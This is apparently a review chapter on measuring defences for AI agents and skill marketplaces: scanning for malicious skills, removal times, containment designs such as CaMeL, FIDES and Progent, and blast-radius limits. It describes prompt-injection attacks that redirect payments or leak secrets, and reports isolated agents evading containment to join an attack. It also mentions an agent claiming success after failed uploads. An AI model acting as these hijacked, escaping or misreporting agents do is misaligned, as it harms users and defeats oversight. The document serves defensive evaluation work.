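### When reviewers cannot agree

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) searched 134,934 skills on three live marketplaces for malicious ones. Its system, Locate-and-Judge, runs a small language model over each whole skill and measures the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text. A larger model then judges whether any of the five passages with the most attention is malicious. The larger model cost an estimated $34 for the whole search, compared with $76 for reading every skill in full.

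Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools that don't attack their own user, and 27 as false alarms. They could not settle the other 121. The reported precision of 83% is 131 out of the 158 skills classed as either malicious or false alarms, which leaves out the security tools and the disputed cases.

If security tools count as harmless, precision over all 359 skills lies between 36% and 70%, depending on how many disputed skills are malicious. The search still found 131 malicious skills, 82 of which hid their purpose, including a supposed credential backup that uploaded the user's private keys. A marketplace also has to handle disputed skills, so the published result should include them.

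Holzbauer and colleagues tried to settle doubtful cases by looking at the GitHub project around each skill. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged, they had a language model check whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation. Only 15 remained suspicious. Each check cost about one cent without caching.

This is good evidence that many flags concern ordinary functions, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 cases were harmless. The 15 were cases where the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a respectable project could be left out. Human reviewers judged all 18 repositories they could check to be benign, but by the rule of three, that supports only a claim that fewer than about 17% were malicious.

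### The review load

Suppose the 206 skills ClawScan classified as malicious are the only malicious ones on ClawHub, and a set of scanners detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 60% of the harmless ones. These rates are close to those of the any-scanner rule tested on labelled MCP tools. The scanners would flag about 185 malicious skills (0.9 × 206) and about 40,350 harmless ones (0.6 × 67,247). Reviewers would receive about 40,500 flags, about one in 219 of which would be for a malicious skill.

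The table adds an assumed review time of five minutes per flag.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | True finds | Precision | Hours of review | Finds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 40,534 | 185 | 0.5% | 3,378 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 10% | 6,910 | 185 | 2.7% | 576 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 1% | 858 | 185 | 22% | 71 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1% | 775 | 103 | 13% | 65 | 1.6 |

At a 60% false-alarm rate, one person would need roughly two years of full-time work to find 185 malicious skills. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces this to about two weeks. Also lowering the detection rate to 50% saves only another six or seven hours but finds 82 fewer malicious skills, so the number found per hour should always be reported with an estimate of how many were missed.

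Marketplaces also keep growing. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* shows new skills reaching hundreds per day by early February 2026. At 500 per day, a 60% flag rate would create 25 hours of review every day at five minutes per flagged skill, not counting updates. Gao and colleagues report that skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million skills by October.

Studies usually report how many items reviewers examined but not how long the review took. In *Technical Report* (2026), Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills but said they did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged. The count therefore depends on how many reviewers were available as well as how many skills were malicious.

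Automated checks can reduce the number of skills that people have to review. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used pattern matching and a language model to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287. They ran these in sandboxes containing fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the credentials to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 21 in every 100 reviewed, compared with about one in 200 in the example with 60% false alarms.

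### Estimating what everyone missed

The funnel saved reviewers time but missed some attacks. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classed 1.9% as missed attacks that needed several sessions to run, a rate that would mean about 78 among all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test.

The share of malicious candidates that the process confirmed depends on how many of those dormant skills were malicious. It is about two thirds if none were and about 4% if all were. Neither figure covers the 94,093 skills that the first stage had passed, because the recheck didn't sample them.

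Sampling unflagged tools is simple but inefficient when malicious ones are rare. On ClawHub, none of the three scanners flagged 31,853 skills. If a reviewer checked 300 of these at random and found nothing malicious, the rule of three implies that the malicious rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 319 missed skills. ClawScan classified 50 of the unflagged skills as malicious, and a random sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 62% of the time. To show that fewer than 20 were malicious, a reviewer would have to check almost 4,800 skills and find nothing malicious in any of them.

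With the operator's permission, a tester can instead plant skills that imitate attacks but send only invented data to a test server, and keep them out of public search. The share caught estimates the detection rate of the whole process, including human review. This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack planted, so the tester should vary the behaviour, wording and trigger. Planted cases also show how often reviewers mistakenly clear an attack.

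An easier method is to count how many of one scanner's confirmed flaws another scanner also found. The result depends heavily on which scanner's flaws are used. In Zha and colleagues' test of flaws in single tools, SCAN-MCP found 22 of Semgrep's 27 confirmed flaws (81%), 27 of AI-Infra-Guard's 70 (39%) and 14 of the language model's 58 (24%). Together these percentages show that SCAN-MCP missed many real flaws, but none of them is its recall.

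Recall can look too high when it is measured only against malicious skills that similar scanners found. Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills (83%), and the same judge found 81 (62%) when it read whole skills. Skills that both methods missed never reached the reviewers, so they are not counted in the 131. In a laboratory test with known labels, Locate-and-Judge detected only 11 of 21 malicious skills (52%).

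### Time to removal

Detecting a malicious tool protects a marketplace's users only if the marketplace then removes it. The time from report to removal measures how quickly the marketplace responds, but users are at risk as soon as the malicious version is published, so their exposure is measured from publication to removal.

Hosting platforms can remove malicious skills quickly once notified. In 2026, the security company Zenity Labs found a campaign on skills.sh that stole credentials. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the platforms removed the offending entries within twelve hours of notification. The attackers had first published harmless-looking skills and waited for downloads to accumulate before changing them, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes. The twelve hours don't include the time before anyone noticed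 the change.

Marketplaces eventually removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but the attacks had gone undetected for about three months. An average time to removal based only on removed skills would still be too low, because it leaves out malicious skills that nobody has found. A marketplace could report the share of known malicious versions that it removed within a day, a week and a month of publication, counting those still available in the total.

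Removing one listing may not stop the attack. Snyk describes a ClawHub rule that hides any skill with more than three reports until someone reviews it, but notes that clones often appear within hours. In one case, ClawHub removed a malicious skill the day after Snyk's researchers identified it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the attacker then published a renamed version, which gained nearly 100 installs. A measure of removal time should therefore run until the marketplace has removed every copy it can identify.

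### Installs before removal

A malicious skill that stays up for a month without any installs does less harm than one that thousands of people install in an hour. The original skill in Snyk's case had 7,743 downloads when the researchers identified it. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of another malicious publisher's skills. One family of skills in the Zenity campaign had more than 1.7 million installs, although The Next Web notes that this is the number of downloads, not of unique victims.

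Attackers can also inflate the count. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk to push them up the rankings. It would be better to count the distinct accounts or devices that installed the malicious version, excluding automated downloads. Installs of an earlier harmless version should count only if those users later received the malicious update.

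Users remain exposed after a marketplace removes a malicious skill, because deleting the listing doesn't delete the copies on their computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users affected by the Zenity campaign had to remove the skills themselves. Even that may not be enough, because Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found skills that scheduled a separate task on the computer, which kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill.

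Neither ClawHub nor skills.sh appears to publish regular figures for time to removal or the number of distinct users exposed. Most available figures come from security companies' accounts of campaigns they discovered, which probably over-represent large and successful campaigns.

### Coverage of later updates

Approval can stop protecting users once a tool changes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that a user's approval applies to a skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its content, so a modified skill keeps the original approval. MCP tools have a similar problem. Li and Gao (2025) found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that automatic updates can change a tool's description after the user has connected it, and that registries do not keep checking who owns a listed server.

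Update coverage can be defined as:

update coverage = updates checked before users receive them / all updates users receive

A marketplace should also weight its vetting coverage by installs. If it checks 990 of 1,000 updates, its unweighted coverage is 99%, but the ten unchecked updates might belong to its most popular tools and reach most of its users.

No marketplace covered here publishes enough data to calculate either version of the measure. Of the marketplaces studied in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), only ClawHub provides version information. Among its software engineering skills, 969 had a single version and one had 72. These counts show how often developers publish updates, but not whether anyone scanned them in time. ClawHub Security Signals can't supply the missing data because it contains only the latest version of each skill.

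Coverage is especially hard to guarantee when a marketplace only links to files stored elsewhere. Skills.sh downloads skills directly from GitHub, so their content can change without passing through the marketplace. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have claimed. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads, and anyone who took over its repository could have supplied new content under the old listing.

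An outside tester can measure part of this problem without the marketplace's help. The tester records a checksum of each scanned version, then downloads the tool again every day and compares checksums. A mismatch means that new users are receiving content the scan didn't cover. For a tool that runs on its developer's own server, the tester can compare only the name, description and other visible details, so code changes that don't alter those details go undetected.

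## Measuring whether containment prevents unwanted effects

Vetting can miss a malicious update and a filter can miss an injection, so developers also limit what a fooled agent can do. A test of such a limit on the bill-paying assistant should check whether money reached the wrong account or private data left the computer. Counting refused tool calls doesn't measure this, since a refused call may have been harmless and a permitted one may have carried a password.

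CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are containment designs that use ordinary code, not a language model, to check each action against fixed rules. Their guarantees don't depend on how an injection is worded, but they do depend on other assumptions.

### CaMeL: planning before reading outside data

CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

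1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no tool outputs. It writes a Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores tool outputs in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs a fact from a text, it sends the text to a quarantined model, which can return a value but can't call tools that act on the outside world.
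4. The interpreter tracks which data each value came from and checks the arguments of each tool call against security policies.

To pay the electricity bill, the program might open it, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. An instruction in the bill to make a second payment has no effect, because the program is already fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Outside data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add new ones.

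However, an injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, and the program would then pay the wrong person while following its plan. Only a policy on where account numbers may come from can stop this, and like the earlier rule on payees, it could also block payment of the genuine bill.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels all the data an agent handles. In the simplest version, also described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Combined data takes the more restrictive label, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. A confidentiality label can also list the people allowed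 to read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

The model's context also has a label. Once the assistant has read an untrusted email, its later proposals count as untrusted, and a policy can block it from sending money. Without a further mechanism, the assistant could do little after opening its first email.

FIDES avoids this by storing any output that would change the context's label in a variable. The model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs a fact from the contents, a quarantined model reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

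This works best for tasks that need the same tool calls whatever the data says, such as forwarding a bill to an accountant. It is harder with tasks like completing everything due today on a to-do list, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its tool calls.

If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES refuses every tool call that breaks a policy. Its confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent copies or passes on, but not secrets that someone could infer from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a calendar add-on with malicious instructions in its description, so the user still needs tool vetting.

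### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a set of rules between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. The system applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in a colleague's email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. After the agent reads the list, which includes posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes a rule that allows the post.

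A solver, which is a program that can check a logical statement for all possible values, then compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's new rules can take effect without approval only if they allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects all such changes.

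Narrowing the rules can still help an attacker. If the initial rules allow payments to any account, an injection could cause the model to restrict them to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as steering the agent towards one of several valid products.

### Where the guarantees stop

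*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) lists the assumptions behind a similar guarantee. Its design allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every action goes through the check, that the record of influences is complete, that permissions are up to date and that the action carried out is the one the system checked.

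A benchmark can't establish these assumptions because it includes only a fixed set of attacks, and a proof about the design can't show that the software follows it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't count their AgentDojo runs as evidence that the defence prevents harmful effects, because those runs only read data.

Records of influence can be incomplete. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) studied CaMeL's interpreter and found two gaps. First, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, but CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes it. Second, each retry starts with clean labels, even though the previous refusal may have depended on a secret. Ordinary injection benchmarks would probably not expose either gap.

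The guarantee can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each using CaMeL without security policies. One agent read a database containing an injection, and a coordinating agent put the result into its instructions to a third. The third agent's planning model treated everything in those instructions as a trusted request and included an email to the attacker in its plan. In their wider benchmark, the ASR was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% when agents passed outside data through a separate channel. The 0.2% alone would have given little sign that the guarantee could fail.

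### The original AgentDojo results

Singh and Srinivasa note that CaMeL's developers report that it solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A loss of seven percentage points is small for a defence that claims provable security, but *Kairos* measured a benign utility of only 38.0% for CaMeL with a different model.

Costa and colleagues found that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped all of AgentDojo's injections, and that attacks succeeded when the researchers turned the policy checks off. According to Garby and colleagues, this result excludes two injections that FIDES's policies were not designed to cover. In one, an agent can trigger AgentDojo's test for a successful attack just by quoting a hotel review.

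With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, so the basic agent in the first comparison was presumably subject to the same policies. The 8% is therefore a gain over a cruder way of enforcing the policies, not over an undefended agent.

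Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. Singh and Srinivasa report that, in the same evaluation, benign utility fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, while utility under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Utility under attack probably rose because a blocked agent could return to the user's task.

These results come from a setting that imitated a careless user by approving every proposed expansion of the rules. The guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore contributed little to the 1.0%. The initial rules provided most of the protection, with an ASR of 2.5% without any updates. The tests used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and independent testers have since tried adaptive attacks on Progent.

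### CaMeL with its policies on and off

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran each of the 16 user tasks three times without attacks and planned three runs for each of the 144 combinations of task and attack. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the table differ.

| Model and policies | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
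| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 96 of 135 (71%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 70 of 233 (30%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 104 of 144 (72%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 148 of 357 (41%) | 0 of 357 |

With the policies off, CaMeL still planned before reading outside data, and this alone stopped almost all the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would not normally contain. Two of these attacks still succeeded, one with each model. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could select any of them.

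Turning the policies on prevented the remaining five successful attacks, but it also stopped 30 of the 66 benign runs that had completed without them. This looks like a poor trade-off against AgentDojo's attacks, which mostly try to redirect an agent. The policies would matter more against an attacker who knew about CaMeL, because that attacker would concentrate on changing a value inside a valid plan, such as the account number.

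The size of the utility loss is uncertain because there are only 16 different tasks. For GPT-5.2, the 95% intervals for utility are roughly 43–90% with policies off and 11–64% with them on. Utility with policies on was also low in a separate test that Garby and colleagues cite, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 AgentDojo Slack tasks.

The original 77% covers all of AgentDojo, not just banking. Banking tasks often require the agent to take payment details from a file, which strict policies are bound to obstruct. The models also differ, and Garby and colleagues did not test how much each factor contributed.

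Their own agent, Randori, lets the planning model mark certain outside values as acceptable before it has read them. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 benign runs with these exceptions and 30 without them. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labelling a file as untrusted does not show whether its payment request is genuine.

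### Adapted versions in a coding agent

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results when they adapted CaMeL and Progent to a coding agent whose only tool is a shell, where it can run any command. The table shows results for the same 200 combinations of task and attack under each defence.

| Model | ASR: none | ASR: CaMeL-style | ASR: Progent port | Utility: none | Utility: CaMeL-style | Utility: Progent port |
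|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither version clearly reduced attack success for any model. Attack success clearly increased only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent port. That increase is hard to interpret because a spending limit had cut short many of this model's undefended runs in the main benchmark.

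The adaptation explains much of CaMeL's result. Nguyen and colleagues kept a data-flow policy based on the user's request but dropped the interpreter and the quarantined model. The coding agent still chose its next command after reading outside text, so it lacked the control-flow integrity that had stopped nearly all the attacks in the banking tests.

Progent's original rules rely on separate, typed arguments, which the port lacked, so Nguyen and colleagues had to break each free-form command into parts and compare these with a list of permitted operations. They describe porting Progent's rule format and its policy of refusing by default, but not its rule updates. If they left these out, that may explain some of the lost utility, since the commands a coding agent will need often can't be predicted until it has seen the project.

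Even a perfect adaptation would have left other differences. The attacks include changing a package's version number and weakening a build script, and many coding tasks need permission to edit the same files. None of the 20 attacks in this comparison belongs to the benchmark's data-theft category, where a check on outgoing data would have helped most.

The scoring also differs. A language model counted a run as compromised if the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the attack had no effect, so a defence could get no credit for blocking a harmful command that a fooled agent proposed. These results give good reason not to assume that a partial port of either design will work in a shell, but they don't measure how many harmful effects the original designs would prevent.

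### When an approved destination receives a secret

In November 2026, Singh and Srinivasa of Suprep AI Labs measured unwanted effects directly. Some of their tasks require a coding agent to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attack, an injected instruction tells the agent to send a file of secrets to the same service.

The defence combines three components. A guard checks each proposed tool call, and a sandbox blocks network access and changes to protected files. Because the sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, a mediator outside it sends any web request that the guard approves. A fifth configuration adds a check that refuses any request containing a complete line from a known source of secrets.

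The pilot had seven attacked and four benign tasks, and the larger study had 18 attacked and 12 benign tasks. Each task ran twice in each configuration, for 110 runs in the pilot and 300 in the larger study.

| Configuration | Harmful attacked runs, pilot | Benign utility, pilot | Harmful attacked runs, larger study | Benign utility, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
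| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Same, with line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but every benign task that needed the network failed. Its benign utility was therefore 75% in the pilot, where a quarter of the benign runs needed the network, and 50% in the larger study, where half did. Testers could get almost any figure by changing that proportion, so they should report utility separately for tasks that need the restricted resource.

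The mediator restored every benign upload but also delivered secrets. The guard had approved the service's address without checking the contents of the request, and the mediator relied on that approval, which did not limit what data could be sent. The sandbox could not block the secrets because the request no longer passed through it.

The line check stopped the disclosures in the pilot. In the larger study, it missed two disclosures in which the secret appeared in a different form from the one it searched for. Both came from the same task, so they show one weakness but don't establish a general failure rate.

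A stricter rule allowed only a few exact versions of a fixed public message. In a separate test, it blocked both attacked uploads, but it also blocked both benign ones because the agent had written a line break differently. After Singh and Srinivasa changed the rule to accept harmless formatting differences, it allowed both benign uploads and still blocked both attacked ones. This kind of rule works when the permitted message is known in advance, as with a standard status report, but a free-form summary would need a different kind of check.

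All of these are small tests with one locally run model and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. With no harmful runs in 36, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is about 8%. That bound is optimistic because some runs repeat the same task and so are not independent.

### Recording what happened

A tester can do the same for the bill-paying assistant by recording effects separately from the defence's own logs. Before each run, the tester resets the simulated accounts and plants a different invented secret, such as a password. If the secret turns up on a server, the tester can tell which run it came from. Singh and Srinivasa ran two receiving servers, one approved and one not, and compared the agent's files before and after each run. For the assistant, the tester would also compare the bank's transaction record in the same way.

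The same run should also be used to check whether the agent completed the user's task. If the task was to send a report, the approved server must have received it, however well written the draft is. In Singh and Srinivasa's test of the exact-message rule, the agent claimed success after all four refused uploads, although the server had received nothing.

A test of containment needs both attacked and benign runs. In the pilot, all 14 attacked runs under the sandbox passed the check on the user's task. A tester who looked only at those runs would have missed that the sandbox had broken uploads.

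Half of the attacked runs in the pilot did no harm even without a defence. The published totals should include these runs, but as with any attack success rate, they should not be counted as harm that a layer prevented.

Searching only for the exact secret can miss disclosures. In a further 72-run study by Singh and Srinivasa, the detector missed three transmissions in which the secret had been transformed. The researchers found them later because they had kept the data that the servers received. Including these transmissions raised the number of harmful runs under the guard from two of six to four of six. Keeping this data lets a tester repeat the search, but no search covers every transformation.

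An agent can disclose a secret without copying it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent cleaning up a list of real and invented records. The agent refuses to delete the real ones and so reveals which they are. The study concerns people who question an agent, not prompt injection, but any test that looks only for copied text would miss such disclosures. For tasks with sensitive records, a tester may need to check whether an outsider could work out the secret from everything the agent did.

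Missing results, like failed scans, need their own category. In an 80-run follow-up with a commercial-style guard and sandbox, a language model used as a judge failed to return a usable verdict in 12 runs. The software blocked the calls, and Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored. Of the 12 attacked runs that combined the guard, sandbox and mediator, five were unscored and two of the other seven were harmful, so the true number of harmful runs could have been anywhere from two to seven.

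### Counting requests for approval

A containment layer can avoid failing a task by asking the user for permission, so measuring benign utility alone can miss much of the burden on the user. In the CaMeL reruns with GPT-5.2, turning the policies on reduced the number of completed benign runs by 14. If policy refusals caused all of these failures, asking the user could have let those runs finish, but each would have needed at least one question.

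A low approval rate can easily understate how much human review a defence needs. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of proposed rule changes in Progent needed approval, but the number of requests per task also depends on how many changes the model proposes. With ten changes per task, 6% would mean an average of 0.6 requests. In Progent's fully manual setting, a person also reviews the first rules for every task, which would raise the average to 1.6.

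That setting reduced the ASR from 1.0% to 0%. Someone reviewed at least one set of rules in every run, so preventing each additional attack took at least 100 reviews. Every run in the calculation contained an attack, so ordinary use, where attacks are rare, would require far more reviews for each attack prevented. The result also depends on careful reviewers, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests lead to fatigue.

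The number of approval requests depends partly on the order of the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* explains that CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context, which leaves more actions available under the policies. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that acting before reading someone else's input can have a similar benefit. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the rent to a saved account and summarise the inbox. Paying first needs no approval because the context is still trusted, but if the assistant reads the inbox first, a system that labels the whole context may have to ask the user to approve the payment.

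For each run, the tester should record how many approval requests the user received, what information each one showed and whether the user approved it. The tester should count requests caused by an attack separately from those caused by ordinary work. Results should include the share of tasks completed without any requests and the share completed when the user answers them. A defence that completes 75% of tasks is less useful if it sends the user a request in every task than if it does so in one task out of 20.

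## Measuring how far damage spreads and how fast it is stopped

A test that counts harmful runs gives each of them the same weight. The attack success rate (ASR) rises by the same amount whether the bill-paying assistant sends an attacker $5 or empties the account. Two assistants could both have an ASR of 5% even though one can lose at most $300 and the other can lose its user's savings and every email in the inbox.

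*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tests agents that analyse data and reports the size of an attack's effects alongside the ASR. For attacks that take control of the agent, it records the furthest point any unauthorised effect reaches, on a five-level scale. At one level, for example, the effect reaches the sandbox where the agent runs but not the host computer. The levels have an order but no units, so a tester should report how many attacks reached each level rather than an average level.

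### Reach, severity, reversibility and time

Blast radius usually means everything a compromised agent can reach or change before someone stops it. Some authors use the term for reach alone and others for a combined score, so it helps to measure four things separately:

- **Reach** is the set of accounts, files and systems that the agent can affect.
- **Severity** is how much harm it does to each of them.
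- **Reversibility** is how much of that harm the user can undo.
- **Time to containment** runs from the start of the compromise until no further harm can occur.

How far damage spreads can affect whether it can be undone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the primary data and the recovery data. A backup normally makes deletion reversible, but not if the agent can delete the backup too.

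Containment can also seem complete before it is. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials to build a message board. A monitor detected the activity, but nobody recognised how serious it was, so the agents kept running. OpenAI later stopped the experiments and erased the repository involved. Within two days, new agents had built another board, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Measuring only the time until the first shutdown would have missed the second board and the attack.

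### A limit on what delegated agents can reach

An agent often hands part of its task to another agent, which may delegate further. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a formal definition of how far damage could spread at each point in such a chain. In slightly simplified notation, the maximal blast radius of agent p is:

BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : w(r) ≤ B(p) − C(p)}

R(p) is the set of resources the agent has permission to use, and w(r) is a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage possible through resource r. B(p) is the agent's blast-radius budget, and C(p) is the part already used. The result is the set of resources the agent can reach, which are those it has both permission to use and enough budget left for.

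Muruaga proves that a delegated agent can never reach anything its parent could not:

BR(child) ⊆ BR(parent)

The proof has two steps. First, the child's permissions are the overlap between its parent's permissions and those of its own role, so R(child) cannot contain anything new. Second, the child's budget can't exceed its parent's, and the child inherits the amount its parent has already used, so any resource within the child's remaining budget is also within its parent's. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the child, as long as the software enforcing the rules remains secure.

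The theorem allows a child to reach exactly as much as its parent. Muruaga suggests cutting the budget by 30% at each delegation, and calculates the weights as follows:

w = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
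| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose the user starts with an unused budget of 1. The first agent gets 0.7, which is enough to reach the document and the calendar entry. The second gets 0.49 and can also reach both. The third gets 0.34 and can reach only the calendar entry.

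### What the limit depends on

The proof requires the weights to be the same throughout the chain, but not to be correct. If someone gave external email a weight of 0.1 by mistake, the theorem would still hold, and all three agents could send the user's data to an attacker. With the suggested weight of 0.78, none of them could send an email even if the task required it.

There is also no agreed way to combine the scores. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) use the highest of three scores (for confidentiality, irreversibility and scope), whereas Muruaga uses a weighted sum. For example, a password that affects one person and is easy to change might score 0.1 for scope, 0.1 for irreversibility and 1 for sensitivity. Its weighted sum is 0.28, below the shared document's 0.40. Using the highest score reverses the order, with 1 for the password and 0.6 for the document.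 Shi, Du and colleagues also assign their scores by hand, so neither ranking has evidence behind it.

A single weight per resource also misses differences between actions. The same payment tool can send $5 or $8,000, and Muruaga leaves checks on the details of individual calls to other defences. The theorem compares each agent only with its parent, so two agents working in parallel could together exceed their parent's remaining budget unless the software deducts both agents' actions from one shared total.

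Muruaga tested the software on 99 delegation chains of two to eight steps, and all produced the expected result. This is evidence that the code follows the rules, but it doesn't show that the weights reflect real damage. In a separate test on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly to simulate a fully compromised model. The defence cut the success rate of data theft and similar attacks from 75–100% to zero. However, Muruaga attributes this mainly to rules against combining certain actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message, rather than to the blast-radius budget.

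Those rules were sensitive to configuration mistakes. None of 544 data-stealing attacks in another benchmark succeeded when the list of forbidden combinations was complete, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair. The evaluation includes no comparable test of mistakes in the weights.

### Expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank estimates its expected loss by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt it would lose and the amount owed. For an agent, the equivalent is:

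expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × exposure

Exposure is the amount within the agent's reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius. They calculate severity by multiplying the size of the harm by the share that the user can't recover, so severity includes reversibility. That share is one minus the chance of detecting the harm in time and then undoing it.

As with false alarms, the risk builds up over a task. If each of T independent steps has probability h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one is:

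1 − (1 − h)^T

At h = 0.1%, this gives 1.19% for 12 steps and 2.37% for 24. Nagaraj and Lee describe the increase as faster than linear, but under the formula, doubling the steps always less than doubles the risk. The formula assumes h is constant, so real risk could grow faster if an injection read early in a task makes every later step more dangerous.

The formula can be applied to the bill-paying assistant with and without a payment cap. All of these inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration:

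- Each tool output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a theft.
- The assistant reads 1,000 outputs a month.
- The account holds $8,000.
- A theft continues until the user notices it.
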